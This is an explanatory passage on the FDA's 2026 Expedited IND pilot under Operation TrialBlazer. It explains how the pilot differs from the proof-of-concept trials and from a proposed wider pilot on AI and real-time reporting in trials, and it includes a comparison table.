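The pilot for early drug research that the FDA launched in 2026 is separate from the proposed wider pilot. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reported on this Expedited IND pilot, which the agency first mentioned in June and opened on 15 September. It is part of Operation TrialBlazer, a set of HHS reforms to clinical research.

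The FDA (2026) wants first trials to start sooner after sponsors begin work on an IND (the application to begin testing a drug in people). Outside experts, such as academic medical centres or contract research organisations, would advise sponsors on laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing and trial design.

The FDA would also review parts of the application as they became ready. For example, a sponsor could submit its animal results while still completing the manufacturing data. Meanwhile, the ethics board could review the protocol and the hospital could prepare to enrol patients. None of this requires AI or a live feed of trial data.

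| | Proof-of-concept trials | Wider pilot | Expedited IND pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Phase 1b and Phase 2 | Early-phase trials | Before the first trial in people |
| What the FDA is testing | Reporting agreed signals during a trial | AI in trials, possibly with real-time reporting | Outside expert advice and review in parts |
| Status in early December 2026 | Announced as initiated in April | Proposed, with no published criteria or participants | Launched in September, with applications due by 30 October |

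The wider pilot and the Expedited IND pilot could overlap in the decision on whether a Phase 1 study may proceed. The FDA makes that decision when it reviews an IND, and in the request for information it gave the decision as an example of one that AI might inform. But the Expedited IND pilot cannot reduce the "dead time" that Makary complained about, because he counted from the start of Phase 1 and the pilot deals with the period before it.

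The FDA (2026) announced the programme's final design on the day it began accepting applications. RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports that Diamantas later said there was significant public interest in the programme. That interest is not evidence of demand for the wider pilot, since a company may want help with its first application without wanting the FDA to follow its trial in real time.
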